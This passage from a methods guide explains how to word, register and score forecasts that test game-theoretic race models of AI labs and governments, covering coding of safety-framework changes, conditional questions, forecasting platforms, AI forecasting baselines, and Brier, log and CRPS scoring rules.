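If a modeller wants to register the claim that competition will weaken safety frameworks, the hardest part is "competition", because coders can see that a document changed but not why. It is better to leave the cause out of the question and let models with different mechanisms give different probabilities. The modeller can add a companion question about whether the company cites competitors' behaviour as a reason when it announces the change.

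It also helps to have a separate question for each company, as will_aldred (2024), in *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior*, does. Race models often predict different behaviour from leaders and followers, and a question about "any developer" hides that difference. One version might be:

*Between January 1 and December 31, 2027, will Google DeepMind publish a version of its Frontier Safety Framework that weakens at least one safeguard on the registered list, compared with the version in force on December 31, 2026?*

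| Point to fix | Rule |
|---|---|
| Actor | Google DeepMind, or whoever controls its most advanced models after a merger, sale or change of name |
| Act | Publishing a new version, or withdrawing the framework without replacing it |
| Threshold | One listed safeguard that the coders mark as weaker |
| Dates | The publication date in UTC, taken from the first archived copy if the company gives none |
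| Sources | Archived copies of the company's public documents |
| Judge | Two coders, plus a third if they disagree |
| Renamed or divided policy | Compare the old framework with all the documents that replace it |
| Secret change | Does not count, because the question concerns published commitments |

The coding guide has to define "weaken". Coders take one safeguard at a time and decide whether the new text permits something that the old text ruled out. They mark the safeguard as weaker if, for example:

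- "will" has become "may", "aim to" or "recommend";
- the company now has to act only if its competitors do;
- the safeguard starts at a higher level of danger or on a later date;
- it covers fewer models or fewer kinds of attacker;
- it has disappeared, and no replacement document contains it.

A safeguard is not weaker if the company has only moved it or reworded it without changing what it permits. Strengthening one safeguard does not cancel the weakening of another. Coders should judge only the text, not what they expect the company to do in practice.

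### When two coders disagree

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is good for coders to practice on because readers disagreed about it. Anthropic's dated log of policy changes makes the versions easy to find, but coders should compare the full texts because the company writes the log's summaries.

Some safeguards are easy to code. As Williams and Freund report, Anthropic commits to keeping at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, so both coders would mark those as not weaker. It also recommends that developers give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it promises only to "strive to advance" its recommendations. Some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy, so both coders would mark them as weaker.

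The commitment to pause is harder to code. Coder A marks it as weaker because the new version drops the language that implied it. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* supports this, describing Anthropic as no longer committed to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else releases one first.

Coder B sees no weakening, because there was no real commitment to weaken. An earlier essay, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, argued that the policy never strictly required a pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* likewise wrote that a pause ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

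A third coder then reads both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them or what the race models predicted. The guide excludes arguments about what Anthropic would really have done, so the third coder compares the texts and marks the safeguard as weaker, making the vote two to one. Coder B's argument still matters for interpreting the result, because if the old promise had little force, dropping it is weaker evidence of competitive pressure.

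Coders should practise on old revisions before anyone registers a forecast, and report how often they agree. Suppose they code 40 safeguards, agree that 8 are weaker and 26 are not, and split on the remaining six, with each marking three as weaker. They agree 85% of the time. But each has marked 11 of the 40 as weaker, and two people who did that at random would agree about 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

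(0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If practice gives a kappa near 0, the modeller should rewrite the guide.

Coding errors make forecasts less informative. Suppose one model gives an event 20% and another gives it 80%, so a Yes favours the second by a factor of 4. If one in ten final codings is wrong, the chances of a recorded Yes become 26% and 74%, and the factor falls to about 2.8.

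### Conditional questions

Race models often give different predictions of how one side will respond to the other, such as what a lab will do if its rival slows down. A conditional question tests these predictions by specifying a condition and an outcome, each with its own criteria and dates. One example is "If the United States publishes a rule adding a restriction on AI chip sales to China between January 1 and March 31, 2027, will China announce a new export restriction on chipmaking materials within 60 days?" If there are two US rules, the 60 days run from the first. If no such rule is published, the question is void and nobody scores it.

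On Metaculus, for example, fifteen forecasters estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in May 2030 if three AI labs constrained their models' capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they didn't. The condition resolved to No, so Metaculus annulled the 2030 forecast. The claim that restraint would delay AGI by about two years can therefore never be tested directly.

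A void question provides no evidence about which model predicts the response better. Suppose one model gives a 70% chance that China will respond to a new US restriction, another gives 30%, and no restriction appears. The 70% and 30% don't affect the probability of this result, which depends only on how likely the restriction was. Counting the question as a No would wrongly give the second model a better score. If the models also give different probabilities that the restriction will appear, the modeller should register that as a separate question.

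The resolution of a conditional question does not show what effect the condition had. A strong new Chinese model might lead the United States to tighten its rules and, independently, lead American labs to speed up. A forecaster could then correctly predict that labs would speed up if the rules were tightened, even if the rules had no effect on the labs' speed.

A modeller can estimate how many conditional questions will resolve by adding up the probabilities of their conditions. For example, the baseline chance of a new US chip restriction within three months is 45%. If 20 questions have conditions with that probability, about 9 should resolve and 11 should be void. But if all 20 depend on the same restriction, there is a 55% chance that every one will be void. Allowing a full year for the restriction reduces that chance to about 9%.

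Questions that depend on a rare condition seldom resolve. In mid-2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 10% chance that three labs would commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. With conditions that unlikely, a modeller would have to write about a hundred questions to get ten that resolve. Fewer questions are wasted if the modeller registers one forecast with the condition and another without it, because one of the two will apply whether or not the condition is met. But if the condition is rare, most of the forecasts that apply will be about what happens *without* it.

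Questions can also be annulled for other reasons. Metaculus (2024) opened a question about AI in February 2024 and annulled it the following January, when forecasters gave it a 90% chance of resolving yes. Modellers should list every ground for annulment in advance, or they will be tempted to fault the wording of a question that their model is about to get wrong.

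## Registering the forecasts and using forecasting platforms

After wording the questions, a modeller has to put them on public record together with everything that produced the probabilities. If the record contained only "28% chance of a pause", nobody could later check whether the model implied 28%, or whether the modeller tried several sets of assumptions and kept the answer that felt safest.

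### What to deposit

A complete registration contains:

- the model's code, with software versions and the random seed, so that an outsider who runs it gets the same numbers;
- the probability distribution for each parameter, and the weight on each version of the model if the forecast is for a whole family;
- the bridging assumptions, and the variations on them that the modeller intends to report;
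- the full text of every question, including those on which the model looks likely to do badly or agrees with its rivals;
- each model's probability for each question, and its joint probabilities for events that could share a cause;
- the baseline forecasts, with the time at which the modeller recorded them;
- the scoring rule, and the treatment of void questions;
- the date on which scoring stops;
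- the rules for amendments.

Leaving out unpromising questions can make a worthless model look good. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin gets at least eight right about 5% of the time. If they prepare twenty such sets and publish only the best, there is about a two in three chance that it has at least eight right.

Letting modellers choose when to stop scoring causes a similar problem. Suppose two models are equally likely to do better on any question. A modeller who checks the tally after every result has an 82% chance of seeing their own model ahead at some point in the first twenty questions, and could write the paper then.

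Amendments are harder to handle because a modeller can have good reasons to change a forecast. Anyone who registered a low probability of an OpenAI pause in a June 2026 forecast would have wanted to raise it after August. The modeller can add a new, dated forecast at any time, but the old one should stay on record and still be scored. Scoring both also shows how much of the final accuracy came from the model and how much from reading the news.

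### Where to deposit it

Researchers file their hypotheses in study registries such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) before they collect data. The OSF keeps a dated, read-only copy. An author can keep it private for up to four years or withdraw it, but a withdrawal leaves a public notice. Zenodo, an archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, gives each version of a set of files its own permanent identifier. GitHub, a site for sharing code, is not a substitute because a project's owner can rewrite its history or delete it.

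Forecasting platforms also record the date of every forecast, and far more people look at them. But the modeller gives up some control over the question.

| Place | Permanence | Visibility | Control over wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSF | Read-only copy; a withdrawal leaves a notice | Public, or private for up to four years | Full |
| Zenodo | Fixed files for each version | Public or restricted | Full |
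| Metaculus | Dated forecasts, but staff can annul a question | High among forecasters | Shared with the platform's editors |
| Manifold | Dated bets | Varies with the question | Whoever creates the question writes it and usually resolves it |
| Kalshi | Dated prices | High, since the press quotes them | None, because the exchange writes the contract |

A modeller can combine these by depositing the whole package in a registry or archive and then posting the same questions, word for word, on a platform. If an editor changes the wording, the modeller should treat the edited version as a separate question, since small changes in wording can reverse an answer.

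### What registration did for the race experiment

Researchers in this field rarely register anything, but Fernández Domingos and Han did for the race experiment described earlier. They filed two hypotheses with the OSF on May 24, 2024, and both failed.

The group with a maximum risk of 60% (105 people) and the group with a maximum risk of 90% (136 people) chose Unsafe almost equally often, with a difference of less than 3% of a standard deviation. The players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, did not predict how they played either.

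The researchers added the group with a maximum of 10% after seeing the first results. Many people had opened with Unsafe and then reacted to their opponent, which the original model had not predicted. The researchers revised the model, and the new version implied clearer differences at lower levels of risk. They began collecting data from the 10% group in November 2024, and this group did choose Unsafe more often than either of the others.

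The theory failed its original test, and a revised version passed a later one. Without the registration, a reader who saw three groups and a significant difference could easily conclude that the theory had passed its test. The later result deserves some credit because the revised prediction came before that group's data. Researchers in this position can file a dated amendment before the new data arrive, so that the revised prediction also counts as registered.

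The exploratory findings on copying a rival and on falling behind have weaker support. The researchers analysed 2,888 choices by 338 participants. A player's odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe, depending on the version of the analysis. The effect was significant in all four versions that included the opponent's last move. But the researchers also ran the type of regression they had registered for the question about risk appetite, which allows some pairs of players to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that regression, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for players who had just played Safe, and the effect was just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore be a difference between pairs.

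The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but this is the less robust result. The effect is significant in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048) but not in a version that leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113). It also applies mainly to players who had just played Safe. Among those who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and whoever was ahead played Unsafe slightly more often.

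The fullest analysis reports ten effects. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 40%. A standard correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. After this correction, the effect of copying is still significant (its p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.02), but the effect of falling behind is not (0.048 to 0.48).

Both findings therefore need to be tested on new data, with the analysis and the expected direction fixed beforehand. One option is to freeze the four-strategy model at the settings that best fit the existing data and register the share of Unsafe choices it predicts for an untested maximum risk, such as 30%. Another is to match people with a computer opponent that plays Unsafe at random. The researchers acknowledge that each choice in their data reflects the whole history of the game, and a random opponent would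 address this problem because its moves would not depend on the player's earlier choices.

Neither experiment would test developers. To do that, a modeller could register the probability that a second developer weakens a listed safeguard within six months of the first, and the probability that a developer weakens one in a six-month period when no other has. If developers copy each other, the first probability should be higher. If falling behind matters, the developers that weaken safeguards should more often be those that rank low on a named capability index.

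(The researchers plan to publish the data on the OSF and the code on Zenodo. That will let others rerun the analysis, but code deposited after the results can't establish what a model implied before them.)

### What forecasting platforms add

On a forecasting platform, other people predict the same events, and their combined estimate is a baseline that the model should beat. This can be hard to do. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

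Outsiders can also write questions. A modeller who writes all of them will tend to choose events that suit the model, even with honest intentions, so it helps to include a few from someone who has never read the paper. On Metaculus or Kalshi, the person who decides the answer has no stake in which race model predicts best.

Several platforms have questions about what developers and governments will do. Metaculus has asked about pauses and joint commitments by labs, and people have bet on pauses at Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes one about whether the United States or Britain will enact tax incentives before 2029 for companies that pass an independent security audit of their AI. None of these questions is about how one lab will respond to another, so a modeller would probably have to propose questions of that kind.

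The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys a chosen group of experts instead of anyone who wants to take part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, also surveys superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the public.

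Most of LEAP's questions are about AI's capabilities and economic effects. The wave reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covered coding benchmarks, hiring, company valuations and data centres. But the institute takes suggestions through an online form. According to a reply under *Introducing LEAP*, it has also asked panellists open questions and turned their most common answers into forecasting questions for the next wave. A race modeller could use the same method to find out which moves by labs the experts consider plausible.

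One LEAP question does concern state strategy. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released both models, but a more loosely worded question would have resolved Yes.

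A panel can also supply inputs for a model, which stops the modeller from choosing convenient ones. The same survey's forecast was a 62% chance, or about 4% a year, that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median expert gave 5% by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, or about 0.2% a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a decade as the unit of time, these rates correspond to dangers of roughly 0.4 and 0.02. Both are below the illustrative cutoff of 0.5, so a modeller who used either as a fixed value would put the chance of a pause at about 5% instead of 28%. The modeller would still have to justify which of the two events counts as the disaster in the model.

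LEAP has so far been a poor guide to the speed of AI progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a hard coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A race model that took its dates from LEAP could describe how labs behave correctly and still give the wrong dates.

An earlier project illustrates the limits of crowd forecasts as evidence. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote three scenarios about the AI industry and tension between the United States and China (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, 2020). According to CSET's *Future Indices*, CSET then picked measurable indicators, asked a crowd to forecast them, and compared the forecasts with projections from past data to find where the crowd expected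 a break in the trend. The preliminary results favoured two outcomes, both with rising tension and more military spending on AI research.

Forecasting platforms are a quick way to learn which future a crowd considers likely, because nobody has to wait for the outcomes. But crowd forecasts can't replace scoring a race model against those outcomes. If the crowd and the model share a mistaken view of China, the crowd's forecasts will appear to support the model.

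### Thin crowds and bad incentives

Questions about AI strategy often attract few forecasters. The Metaculus question about pausing all training runs had only 85 forecasters in mid-2025, and others had far fewer. With so few people, one enthusiast can move the estimate a long way. Small betting markets have a similar weakness, because false information is easy to produce. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes a fake poll about a Michigan Senate race, after which the incumbent's price on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63 before partly recovering.

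Rewards can also steer good forecasters away from the questions that race modellers need. Many platforms have used the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), for which lower is better. Someone who knows that an event has probability q, and says so, expects a score of

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

A forecaster who knows that an event has probability q can expect a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.09 when q is 10% or 90% and 0.25 when q is 50%. Sempere and Lawsen conclude that a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability is between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even if they know the probability exactly. All four candidate events for 2027 with a usable baseline fall in that range. The modeller has the same incentive to skip questions, and should therefore answer every registered question and compare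 the model with the crowd only on questions that both answered.

Other rewards encourage copying. If a platform scores people relative to the average forecaster, entering the crowd's average on a question you know nothing about is at least as good as leaving it blank. One of the two authors, then among the top 50 forecasters on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer who only copied the crowd could reach the top 100 within a few months. A crowd of 85 may therefore contain far fewer than 85 independent opinions, and its average reacts slowly to news because it still includes outdated copies. Tournaments also give people a reason to withhold what they know. Metaculus has replaced its scoring system since 2021, so the details are out of date, but copying is hard to discourage on any site that displays the crowd's estimate.

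Modellers also copy the crowd's forecasts, perhaps without meaning to. Suppose one race model gives a pause a 28% probability, a rival model gives it 4%, and the crowd forecast is 10%. If a pause happens, the evidence favours the first model by a factor of 7. If both modellers move 70% of the way to the crowd forecast because they worry about looking foolish, they register 15.4% and 8.2%, and the factor falls to 1.9. Both may well get better scores, but the comparison between the models loses most of its value.

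The remedy is to register both the raw output of the code and the modeller's own forecast after looking at everything, including the crowd's forecast. Only the raw output tests the model. It helps to run the code before looking at the platform, though someone who follows AI news closely will already have a rough idea of the crowd's view.

Forecasters may also copy the modeller, by reading a published model and moving their estimates towards its forecasts. To keep this from affecting the recorded crowd estimate, the modeller can deposit the forecasts privately, record the estimate, and make the deposit public the same day. A long private period would be a mistake, because it would let someone make many private deposits and reveal only the successful one.

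### AI forecasters as baselines

A modeller can run an AI forecaster on every registered question, including those with no crowd forecast. By late 2026 its forecasts are a strong baseline, because AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is indistinguishable from zero. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on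 social and political questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July about the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the forecasters had worked largely alone, on questions that favour anyone with a lot of data. The objection about old forecasts doesn't apply to Metaculus, where professionals make new forecasts each season.

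The complaint about data matters more for race models. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment quotes a LEAP report from February 2026 in which many panellists thought AI did well on weather, sport and finance but struggled with geopolitics, where data are sparse. Data are also sparse on questions such as whether Google DeepMind will weaken a safeguard. However, the panellists were judging older systems, and Metaculus' professional forecasters had lost most of their lead over AI by that spring.

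AI forecasters also rely on crowds. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't reliably beat it either. An AI forecast may therefore add little to the price on a question with an active market. An AI's record on market questions may also overstate how well it forecasts questions with no market, where it has no price to copy.

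As with simulated players, the modeller should register the exact systems and prompts, and should run each system both with and without the crowd's estimate. The prompts should leave out the race model's own forecasts. The choice of systems also matters, since the ten best bots roughly tied with the professionals in the summer, but a team of all 274 bots finished about 12 points behind. A modeller without access to a specialised forecasting system can use a general one such as ChatGPT or Claude. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts these only about six months behind the specialised systems.

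Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the problems that AI forecasters have not yet mastered. Many of race models' predictions are conditional, so a modeller should register a second baseline for those questions. The simplest baseline is how often the outcome has happened in the past, whether or not the condition held.

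## Scoring the forecasts

When the deadlines have passed, each registered probability can be compared with what happened. The simplest score, which is the probability that a model gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. A modeller who believes that a pause has a 28% chance can therefore expect about 0.60 points from saying so (0.28 × 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.72), but 0.72 from saying that a pause is impossible.

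The damage can be large in practice. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, scored about 16,000 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of five runs of a weather model, and they tested different widths for the curve. The real errors were about one and a half times as large as the spread of the five runs suggested. Four proper scores were best for curves 1.6 to 2.4 times as wide as that spread, while the simple score was best for a curve one twentieth as wide as the spread, which amounts to claiming near-certainty.

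### The Brier score and the log score

In symbols, the Brier score of a forecast p is (p − x)², where x is the outcome, 1 or 0. (Some authors add the same quantity for the opposite answer, which doubles every score, so it's worth checking which version a paper uses.) Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

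The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when p equals q. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the probability they actually believe, which makes the rule proper.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right and negative for everyone else, so higher scores are better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so the expected score also peaks at p = q.

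Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. If a model treats the events as independent, its total log score is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the whole set of outcomes. For two models, then,

ln(Bayes factor) = total log score of the first − total log score of the second.

The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. Gneiting and Raftery credit this point to the statistician I. J. Good, who called the log Bayes factor the weight of evidence. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that only the logarithmic rule is consistent with using Bayes factors to weight forecasters.

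If a model does not treat the events as independent, the scorer should use its registered joint probability instead of adding the separate log scores. In the earlier simulation, the model gave a 15% probability to both labs announcing a pause. If both did, adding the separate scores would score the model as if it had given that outcome 8%.

### Four events, two winners

Suppose that modelers register probabilities from a racing model and a pacing model for four of the candidate events for 2027. The probabilities and outcomes are invented.

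| Event | Outcome | Racing model | Pacing model | Brier score, racing | Brier score, pacing | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer weakens a listed safeguard | Yes | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.0900 | 0.3600 | 1.75 for racing |
| Three developers adopt a common threshold | No | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 | 1.27 for racing |
| A developer stops frontier training for 90 days | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.8100 | 0.4900 | 3 for pacing |
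| The United States adds a chip restriction | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 1 |
| All four | | | | 0.288 (mean) | 0.291 (mean) | 1.35 for pacing |

The racing model has the slightly better Brier score, but the pacing model has the better total log score, −3.10 compared with −3.40. The difference of 0.30 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.35 in favour of pacing, so someone who began with even odds between the two models should now give pacing a probability of about 58%.

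The third event causes the reversal. Both models gave a 90-day stop a low probability, but the pacing model's was three times the racing model's. In Brier points, racing gains 0.27 and 0.06 on the first two events and loses 0.32 on the third, so it finishes 0.01 ahead. In Bayes factors, the first two events favor racing by 1.75 × 1.27, or about 2.2, and the third favors pacing by 3, so pacing finishes ahead.

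Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that the Brier score depends on absolute differences between forecasts, while the log score depends on relative ones. If the two models had given the third event 1% and 21%, still 20 percentage points apart, racing would have lost 0.36 Brier points instead of 0.32, but the Bayes factor for that event would have been 21 instead of 3.

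The fourth event adds nothing to the comparison, and only dilutes the gap between the averages.

On any single yes-or-no question, the two rules agree about which forecast was better. They can disagree only when scores are added up over several questions, and how often they do varies a lot. Bickel rescored five years of Stanford exams in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers, and the two rules ranked the students almost identically (a correlation of 0.991). Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events, and found a correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster came third under the Brier score but last under the log score, because they tended to give extreme probabilities, some of which were wrong. A test of race models, with few models and few events, is likely to look more like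 the second case.

### Choosing the rule in advance

The registration has to name one of the two rules as the main score. Otherwise, a modeller could wait for the results and announce whichever rule their model won under, and no reader would object because both rules are respectable.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the choice of scoring rule as a value judgement about how much differences near 0% and 100% matter compared with differences near 50%. For example, if an event has a true chance of 1%, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 3%, but the 3% forecast gets a far better expected log score.

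The log score also favours cautious forecasts more than the Brier score does. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that when two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, their expected Brier scores are equal, but the one closer to 50% has the better expected log score. This can hold when the more cautious forecast misses by slightly more. If the true chance is 90%, a forecast of 84% has a better expected log score than 95%, but a worse expected Brier score.

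The log score is the natural main score for choosing between race models because it measures the evidence directly. The modeller can report the Brier score beside it. If the two scores rank the models differently, as in the example, readers should check which event caused the difference and whether the coders coded it correctly.

The log score's great weakness is that a forecast of exactly zero scores minus infinity if the event happens, and no later success can make up for it. An equilibrium model can easily produce such a forecast. The remedy is to give every possible event a probability above zero. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calls this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scottish army to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

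Many scorers impose a floor on probabilities. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of forecasting tests for AI agents, also uses a floor of 0.1%. The floor then determines the penalty for the mistake. If the racing model had given the 90-day stop a probability of zero, the event would favour pacing by a factor of 300 with a floor of 0.1%, and by a factor of 30 with a floor of 1%. It's better for the modeller to build in a chance of mistakes, as described earlier, so that the smallest probability reflects a stated belief about labs, though a registered floor is still useful as a backstop.

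### Dates and quantities

Some predictions are about *when* something will happen, or how much of it there will be. For these a modeller can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(t) be the probability that a model gave to the event happening by time t, and let x be the time when it happened. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ x])² dt,

where 1[t ≥ x] is 1 from time x onwards and 0 before it. This is the Brier score for "will it have happened by t?", added up over every t. Lower is better, and the result is in units of time.

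Suppose models forecast when a developer will next revise its safety framework within a twelve-month window, and the developer revises it at the end of month 3. A model that spread its probability evenly over the first six months scores 0.5 months, and one that spread it evenly over all twelve scores 1.75. A model that put all its probability on the end of month 6 scores 3, the size of its error. If the developer makes no revision in the window, the scorer stops the integral at month 12, and the three models score 8, 4 and 6 months, respectively.

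The log score also works for dates, using the probability density at the actual date instead of a probability. At month 3, the six-month model had twice the density of the twelve-month model, so the Bayes factor is 2 in its favour. But a revision in month 7 would have given the six-month model a score of minus infinity, even though it was only a month out. Unlike CRPS, the log score gives no credit for being close. Metaculus reduces this penalty by adding a small, even density to every forecast.

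A modeller should report scores for dates and quantities separately from scores for yes-or-no events, since errors in months can't be averaged with Brier scores. The two kinds of forecast may also require different skills. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting test that uses a simulated world, some AI models ranked well on yes-or-no questions under the Brier score but lower on quantities under a version of CRPS.

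### Comparing with a baseline

Someone who answered 50% to all four questions in the example would have had a Brier score of 0.25, better than either model. The Bayes factor in favor of these 50% forecasts is 1.4 against the pacing model and 1.9 against the racing model. Comparing the two models only with each other would not have shown that both did worse than 50% forecasts. Metaculus has a version of the log score in which a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. On that scale, the racing model would have averaged about −23 and the pacing model about −12.

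A forecast of 50% is a weak baseline when events are rare. It always gets a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasting a past frequency of 10% should score about 0.09 (lower is better). For the same reason, the score of a model tested on rare events can't be compared with that of a model tested on events with close to even odds. A better baseline is the past frequency or the crowd's estimate, recorded at the same time as the model's forecast, because a crowd that answers a month later has seen another month of news.

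Forecasters often express the comparison as a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's mean Brier score ÷ baseline's mean Brier score).

Against the 50% baseline, racing has a skill of −15% and pacing −16%. However, Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, because the outcomes also change the baseline's score, which sets the scale. Subtracting one score from the other avoids the problem, because the modeller's forecasts can't affect the baseline's score.

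Seismologists have had a worse version of this problem. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability tests rival models on future earthquakes, and some of its experiments used a "parimutuel gambling score", which treats forecasts as bets against other models or against a reference model. Serafini and colleagues proved that the score is improper unless it compares exactly two models directly with each other. In one of their examples, one model gives the true earthquake rate, its rival gives a third of that rate, and both are scored against a reference model that gives five times the true rate. Across 10,000 small areas, the score has a 33% chance of favouring the less accurate model and less than one chance in 10,000 of favouring the accurate one. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

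Rescaling a score can also mislead. In 2026 ForecastBench adopted a "Brier Index", which is based on the square root of the Brier score and is easier to read. The ranking stayed the same. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* reports that the projected date for AI to match superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, purely because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. (Both dates look too late, since the institute judged in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up already.)

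### Questions that a model skipped

If the racing modeller had declined to answer the third question, the racing model's mean Brier score would have been 0.114, against 0.291 for a pacing model scored on all four. Models should be compared only on questions for which they all have forecasts. On the three shared questions, the scores are 0.114 for racing and 0.224 for pacing, and the Bayes factor is 2.2 in favour of racing. This comparison still leaves out the question on which racing did worst, which is another reason to require a forecast for every question. If a model makes no prediction about an event, the modellers should drop that event for everyone before the deadline.

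Large forecasting tests can't require every forecaster to answer every question, so they fill in the missing forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) gives a missing forecast the crowd's value if the question comes from a prediction market, and 50% if it comes from a dataset. A race model scored this way would get credit for the crowd's knowledge. ForecastBench also adjusts scores for question difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Good Judgment objects that each such adjustment adds uncertainty. A handful of race models and a few dozen questions would also provide too little data to estimate difficulty well.

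### Weights, updates and conditions

A modeller may think a 90-day stop matters more than a chip rule and give it more weight. A weighted average of Brier scores is still proper if the weights are fixed in advance, but the choice of weights can decide the result. Doubling the weight of the first event in the example puts racing well ahead, at 0.249 against 0.305, while doubling the weight of the third puts pacing ahead, at 0.331 against 0.393.

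Events should not be weighted by importance in a Bayes factor, because importance affects how useful a forecast is to a government or a lab, but not how much evidence the outcome provides. Doubling the weight of the third event would count the stop as if it had happened twice, and would raise the factor for pacing from 1.35 to about 4.

Weights must also not depend on the outcome, so scorers should not decide afterwards that dramatic events count for more. If events that happen count three times as much as events that don't, a forecaster who believes an event has a 25% chance gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 50%.

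Repeated updates can introduce the same distortion by accident. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) scored a tournament of 398 geopolitical questions by carrying each person's last forecast forward until it changed and averaging the Brier score over days. But a question about whether a pause will happen in 2027 can resolve Yes as soon as one happens, and No only at the end of December. If the average stops at resolution, January's forecast makes up a third of the score when a pause comes at the end of March and a twelfth when none comes, so forecasters can improve their expected score by starting with a higher probability than they believe. Metaculus prevents this by fixing each day's weight in advance and counting the days after an early resolution as zero.

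The main test of a race model should be its first registered forecast. Three hundred daily forecasts of the same pause still count as only one test. Modelers should update their forecasts on the same dates, without seeing the standings. When MacKay was leading his department's World Cup forecasting tournament with a few games left, he switched to more cautious probabilities than he believed in to protect his lead. He points out that forecasters just behind the leader have an incentive to gamble instead.

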